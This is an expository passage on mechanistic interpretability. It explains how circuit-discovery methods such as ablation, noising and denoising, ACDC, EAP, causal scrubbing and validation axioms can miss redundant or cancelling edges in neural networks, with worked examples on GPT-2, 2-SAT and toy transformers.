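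This can also happen when components respond gradually instead of switching on or off. Suppose Y rises with A + B along an S-shaped curve, Y = 1/(1 + e^−(A+B)), and A and B are both 5, so Y is 0.99995. Setting either one to zero lowers Y by 0.007, but setting both to zero lowers it by 0.5, about 75 times as much. An analyst who tested A and B separately and deleted edges with effects below 0.01 would delete both.

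Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which a backup takes over only after the main cause fails. Suppose A is on whenever X is true of the prompt, a backup K is on whenever X is true and A is off, and Y = A OR K. On a prompt where X is true, A is on, K is off and Y is on. If we switch A off, K turns on and Y does not change. If we cut only the edge A → Y, K still receives A's signal and stays off, so Y turns off, which reveals the edge. But cutting K → Y has no effect on such a prompt, because K is off. To find that edge, the analyst has to switch A off and then search again.

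Researchers have found preemption in language models, including "backup heads" that take over when the attention heads that normally perform a task are ablated. Simultaneous overdetermination is less certain. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown it in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add together, so each has a measurable effect of its own. His evidence that overdetermination could be common is indirect, such as the finding that researchers can often remove a large part of a network with little loss of performance.

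Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes just because there are many candidates. A network may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the errors would not be spread evenly. If a network stored an applicant's postcode in several places, for instance, testing one place at a time could miss all of them.

### A chain of edges with no effect at the end

Counterfactual dependence also need not carry through a chain of causes. In Mueller's example, which comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

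Let A be 1 if a boulder rolls, B be 1 if a hiker ducks, and C be 1 if the hiker lives. The hiker ducks exactly when the boulder rolls, so B = A, and lives if the boulder doesn't roll or the hiker ducks, so C = (NOT A) OR B. C is then 1 whatever A is. But if we hold B at 0, switching A from 0 to 1 changes C from 1 to 0. A affects C both directly and through B, and the two effects cancel. An analyst who ablates A and looks only at C will see no change, although the correct graph has all three edges.

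Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, gave conditions under which dependence carries over from A through B to C. In one set of conditions, A can bring about every value of B, and every path from A to C passes through B. Mueller thinks these conditions will rarely hold in a neural network, where many neurons affect B and many paths go around it. The whole residual stream is an exception because everything passes through it, but it is too large to interpret as a single node.

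Methods that judge a component by its effect on the output can therefore lose edges earlier in the network. Earlier researchers had used such a method to study how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list. Their circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next number, but this feature had no incoming edges. Mueller recovered the missing edges by rerunning the method with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. They led back to detectors for individual numbers in layer 0, number sequences in layer 1 and increasing sequences in layer 2.

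Measuring effects at every component would find more edges, but could make the graph too large to understand. Mueller recommends keeping at least some local dependencies and using varied text to filter out dependencies that matter only for a few inputs. He also advises researchers to treat each edge as a local claim, and not to infer from a chain of edges that the first component affects the last.

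### Cutting edges and restoring them

The test at the start of this section fails because it always begins with both A and B on. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with one that begins with both off. The paper uses the usual pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces a signal with its corrupted value. Denoising runs it on the corrupted prompt and restores a signal to its clean value.

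Each test is run on a tiny network to see which edges it finds. In this network, two attention heads each send a constant signal to one component. Cutting an edge sets its signal to zero, and x is the sum of the remaining signals. Both signals are 1, except in the ADDER gate, where the second is 1.5.

| Gate | Output | Both edges present | One edge present | No edges present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
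| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Noising one edge moves the network from both edges present to one, which changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not the OR gate. Denoising one edge moves it from no edges present to one, which changes the output of the OR and ADDER gates but not the AND gate.

Search methods differ in how many of a gate's edges they miss. With noising, ACDC keeps only one edge of the OR gate, and which one depends on the order in which it tests them. Edge Pruning also keeps only one, and which one depends on the starting values of its optimisation. EAP keeps neither, because both gradients are zero. With denoising, the same problems occur for the AND gate.

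Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two tests. For ACDC, they add the change in the clean run to the change in the corrupted run and delete an edge only if the sum is below the threshold. They combine EAP's scores in much the same way. For Edge Pruning, they optimise separately for each test and average the results.

Comparing the two tests also helps to identify the gates. The researchers assign an edge to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do. These labels are reliable only if the two tests are about equally strict. If noising keeps many more edges than denoising, some of the extra ones will be ADDER edges mislabeled as AND. To limit this, they compare circuits with equal numbers of edges.

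### Edges that both tests miss

Some components compute functions that fit none of Chen and colleagues' three gates, although they say that any circuit is a combination of these gates. For example, suppose Y is on if at least two of A, B and C are on, and all three are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one. Noising one edge leaves two signals on, so Y stays on. Denoising one edge turns on only one signal, so Y stays off. Both tests therefore miss all three edges.

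The tests do better if they keep earlier deletions in place, as ACDC does. After noising has removed A, Y needs both B and C to stay on, and after denoising has restored A, restoring either B or C turns Y on. But A itself had no effect when it was tested either way, so the combined method still deletes it.

Both tests also miss the edge from the backup K to Y. In the clean run, K is off because A is on. If X is false in the corrupted run, K is off there too, so replacing its signal in either direction changes nothing. Mueller recommends a broader version of denoising in which the analyst turns on an inactive component, using a high value that need not come from the paired prompt. Turning K on in the corrupted run would turn Y on and reveal the edge.

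### What the combined test finds in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues tested the combination of noising and denoising in GPT-2 Small on three tasks: the task with two names, the task with years, and a task about grammatical agreement. They compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges found by noising alone with circuits of the same size found by using both.

Faithfulness, a standard score, measures how well the circuit does the task when everything else is corrupted. The combined method did not improve this score much for ACDC or Edge Pruning. We would expect this from OR gates, where either of two edges, A or B, is enough by itself, so a circuit with A, B or both would get the same score. If a network had ten OR gates with two inputs each, it would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest circuits with equally good scores, and each of the 20 edges would be missing from half of them. Even a perfect score therefore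 would not show that an edge missing from one of these circuits is absent from the network.

Completeness is a better test for missing OR edges. Chen and colleagues' version removes the circuit from the model and measures how badly the rest performs. If the circuit includes only one of the two OR edges, the other stays in the model and keeps the gate working. Removing the combined circuits hurt performance more than removing the ordinary ones, and the difference was largest for EAP. But completeness can fail to detect missing AND edges. Removing one edge of an AND gate disables the whole gate, so a circuit that includes only one of the edges still gets the full score for that gate.

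They also checked stability by running each method with 30 random seeds and counting the edges that appeared in one circuit but not another. The combined circuits varied less for all three methods at every size, so adding denoising helps. The paper reports only the reductions in this count, so we can't tell how stable the combined circuits are. For the task with two names, the reduction with 5,000 edges was 127 for ACDC, 14.5 for EAP and 509.5 for Edge Pruning. Two such circuits with no edges in common would differ in 10,000 edges, so even the largest reduction is about 5% of the maximum.

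The gates found in GPT-2 Small offer some evidence of redundancy in a real language model. When the researchers removed one edge from what they had identified as an OR gate, the output barely changed. OR gates mostly combined components with the same function. For example, one head received similar signals from several induction heads, which look for repeated patterns. AND gates usually combined components with different functions. This supports the idea that the OR edges back each other up, although the researchers rely partly on earlier work to determine what each head does.

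They acknowledge that it is hard to show their circuits are better than existing ones, because they are about as faithful. But for someone who relies on missing edges, a circuit that restores redundant edges is an improvement even if its faithfulness score stays the same.

### Testing all the absences together

A researcher can test all the missing edges in a finished graph together instead of searching for them one by one. In the OR example, a graph that omits both edges would fail this test. *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, runs such a test by replacing every signal that the graph treats as irrelevant with its value on another input.

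Suppose the input is a list of three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is above 3, and D combines them with OR. The third number and another component, C, do not matter. The test makes two kinds of replacement:

- **Signals that the hypothesis treats as equivalent.** On the input (5, 6, 7), the test can take A's value from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both.
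- **Signals that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.** The test takes C's value from a random input. It also changes the second and third numbers that A receives, since A supposedly ignores them.

The test works back from the output to the input and makes all these replacements in the same run. It then checks whether average performance has changed. Redwood Research uses values from real inputs because setting a component to zero or to its average can give it a value the network never normally produces, and also removes variation between inputs that the network may depend on.

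Suppose Y = A OR B, where A and B are copies of the same fair bit, and the hypothesis includes only the edge from A. The test keeps A's value and takes B's from a random input. Y changes whenever A is off and the new value of B is on, which happens a quarter of the time. If Y were A AND B, it would change whenever A is on and the new value of B is off, also a quarter of the time. The test therefore detects the missing edge in both gates. But if A and B are on for every input in the dataset, every replacement value matches the original and the false hypothesis passes.

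Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. It measured performance on a scale where 100% is the intact model and 0% is what happens when the model's answers are shuffled among the inputs. The hypothesis had three parts: which three heads send important information to the output, what two of them read, and what the third reads. Performance fell as the hypothesis ruled out more connections. The model scored 88% when the first and second parts were tested together, 84% with the first and third, and 72% with all three.

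A second experiment tested explanations of induction heads in a two-layer language model. The simplest explanation, with one source for each of a head's three inputs, recovered only 35% of performance. Allowing information to flow along several more paths raised the score to 86%, so some of the connections that the simplest explanation left out were important.

In a later comment, one author said the project's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which persuaded the group to stop working on it a few months later. He suspected that one reason few researchers had adopted the method was that it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that the method had been useful on very small models, where an explanation of modular arithmetic held up well.

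### False graphs that pass

Redwood Research warns that a false hypothesis can pass the test. The simplest case comes from a comment on the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*. Three components P, Q and R all compute the same quantity s, and the output is

P + Q − R = s + s − s = s

Suppose the hypothesis includes only P. By default, the test takes all of a component's irrelevant inputs from the same random input. Q and R therefore both take the value s′, which gives s + s′ − s′ = s. The output is correct every time, although the graph omits two functional parents.

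Testing Q alone would reveal the problem, because s + s′ − s = s′, which is the answer to a different input. Replacing Q and R with values from two different inputs would also reveal it, since s′ and s″ would usually differ. The appendix describes both ways of sampling as reasonable, but they test slightly different claims.

The graph's claim is true as long as Q and R match, as they do on ordinary inputs. It fails if someone edits one of them or an unusual input makes them differ. An auditor would need to know whether the test included cases where Q and R differed.

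Effects can also cancel on average without cancelling on every input. Redwood Research gives the example of a useful shortcut that other heads suppress because it sometimes gives the wrong answer. On prompts where the shortcut is right, these heads only hurt performance. Suppose the shortcut adds 3 to the correct answer's score, the suppressing heads subtract 1, and another component adds 1, for a total of 3. If the last two contribute zero on average when they take values from random inputs, a graph with only the shortcut also gives an average score of 3, even though both missing edges affect the score.

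A hypothesis can even improve performance by introducing information that the model does not have. In the appendix's example, a model can either guess a random-looking bit or answer "I don't know". In easy rounds, it gains 2 points for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses. In hard rounds, it would gain 10 or lose 20, so it answers "I don't know". Its average score is 0.5 in easy rounds and 0 in hard ones, or 0.25 overall.

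The false hypothesis is that the model outputs the correct bit in hard rounds. The test may then replace a hard round with any round where the hypothesis predicts the same answer. Half of these are hard rounds, where the model outputs "I don't know", and half are easy rounds where it guesses the bit that is correct for the original round. The average score in hard rounds rises to 5. The average in easy rounds falls to 0.25 because half the guesses become "I don't know". The overall average is 2.625, more than ten times the model's real score.

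Comparing the outputs on each input, instead of average performance, would expose this trick, but it would not help with P, Q and R, whose combined output is correct on every input. Redwood Research suggests having an adversary add details to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes. If the adversary adds Q to the graph, the test replaces only R, the output becomes 2s − s′, and the score drops. In their work on weights, Bushnaq and colleagues search for harmful removals for a similar purpose.

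An adversary may want to divide the network's computation in a way that does not fit the original graph. The appendix does not solve this problem, and nobody has found a general way to combine such a division with the graph. Redwood Research suspects that no efficient method can reject every false explanation.

### Checking the intermediate steps

A test that looks only at the output can also approve a graph whose intermediate steps are wrong. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose checking each step as well. Their method needs a translation from the network's activations into the explanation's terms, such as a list of clauses, and another translation back into activations. They state four requirements, which they call axioms, and measure how often each fails:

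1. **Prefix equivalence:** if we run the explanation from the input up to a given step, it predicts the network's state there.
2. **Component equivalence:** if we give one step of the explanation the network's actual state before that step, it predicts the state after it.
3. **Prefix replaceability:** if we replace everything up to a given step with the explanation, the network's final answer stays the same.
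4. **Component replaceability:** if we replace only one step, the final answer stays the same.

Checking steps separately does not establish that they work together. If each of 100 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs and these errors never overlap, the whole explanation could be wrong on every input. The first and third requirements measure the combined error directly.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that solves 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten two-term clauses, such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂), and uses up to five variables. The transformer has two blocks and answers correctly 99.76% of the time.

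They found that the first block turns the text into a list of clauses and the second tries different assignments of true and false to the variables. Of the 512 neurons in the second block's hidden layer, 34 matter, 477 have an output weight towards the answer of at most 0.000001, and the remaining one is barely active. Most of the missing edges from this layer to the answer therefore follow directly from the weights.

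The researchers then described what activates each of the 34 neurons. Their simple rules list assignments for each neuron, which activates if any of them makes the formula true. Some assignments make certain neurons less active. The simple rules omit these influences, but a second set of rules, based on decision trees, can include them. The table shows upper 95% confidence limits on the error rates under the first and third axioms.

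| Explanation up to this point | Network's state predicted wrongly | Final answer changed by replacement |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Hidden neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Hidden neurons, simple rules | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simple rules are much worse at predicting the neurons, but replacing the neurons with them changes fewer final answers. Somebody who looked only at the output would therefore choose the simple rules, even though they omit the suppressing influences. This is another OR gate, because high activation in any one of the 34 neurons is enough for the network to answer that the formula can be true. Many errors in the other neurons can therefore leave the answer unchanged.

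In the first row, by contrast, the explanation predicted every clause in the test set correctly, but replacing the block changed up to 4.2% of answers. The replacement keeps only the clauses and substitutes averages for the block's output at most other positions in the text. It also removes any influence that earlier clauses have on how the block represents later ones. The changed answers are therefore evidence that some of the omitted connections matter.

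Translating the explanation back into activations can also affect the result. The researchers count a neuron as on if its activation is above 0.5, but they set the activation of an "on" neuron to 2 when they put the explanation into the network. Without this increase, replacing the neurons with the decision trees changed 24.9% of answers, and replacing them with the simple rules changed 13.5%. The low rates in the table therefore apply to a version of the explanation with unusually strong signals.

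The translation out of activations matters too. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing explanation of a network that does modular addition. When they counted two intermediate states as equal if both had the same effect on everything that followed, the explanation matched perfectly. When they instead rounded the intermediate values to one decimal place, it failed on essentially every input at the second step. An analyst should therefore state which differences the comparison ignores.

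Redundant components are a problem for this approach too. If two components carry the same information and the explanation is wrong about both, replacing only one may have no effect because the other still works. Palumbo and colleagues suggest treating the pair as one node, but then nobody can check them separately. They also outline an axiom that involves replacing every possible combination of components, but they say they cannot yet check it efficiently. Just 34 components would give about 17 billion combinations.

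### Ruling out an effect without testing every input

All these interventions use particular inputs and replacement values. If the weights are available, researchers can sometimes calculate limits that hold for every input, as Palumbo and colleagues do for the first block of their 2-SAT network. According to their explanation, the second term in each clause collects information from the first term in that clause and largely ignores earlier clauses.

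An attention head gives each position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If position k has score sₖ, its weight is e^(sₖ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all the positions the head can attend to. In the first block, each score depends only on the terms at the two positions and where they are. The researchers can therefore find the lowest possible score for the correct position and the highest possible scores for the others. Together, these give

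weight on position k ≥ e^(min sₖ) / (e^(min sₖ) + Σ e^(max sⱼ))

where the sum covers the other positions.

For example, suppose the correct position's score is always at least 5 and each of nine other positions always scores at most 1. The correct position then gets at least 148.4 / (148.4 + 24.5), or about 86% of the weight, leaving at most about 14% for the other nine combined. With 20 places for terms and ten possible terms for each, there are up to 10²⁰ formulas. This calculation covers all of them, including the vast majority that nobody could test individually.

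This bound does not prove that the other positions have no influence. A small attention weight can still carry a large signal, so the analyst also needs to bound the size of the signals. Attention scores are harder to bound in later blocks because they depend on everything the earlier blocks computed.

Limits on the inputs can sometimes prove that an effect is exactly zero over a stated range. In the earlier example of C = max(0, A + B − 10), the limits on A and B keep C at zero, so no change to A within its range can affect C. Such a proof is stronger than finding no effect in many tests, and it avoids the OR problem because it covers every combination of A and B within their limits.

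The same approach may fail to prove a true absence. Suppose A lies between 0 and 5, P and Q both copy A, and C = max(0, P − Q − 1). P − Q is always zero, so A has no total effect on C. But an analyst who bounds P and Q separately can conclude only that P − Q lies between −5 and 5, which allows C to be as high as 4. To rule this out, the analyst would have to take into account that P and Q are always equal. In a network with many layers, the ranges can keep widening this way until they exclude almost nothing. An auditor should then treat the absence as unproven and keep the edge.
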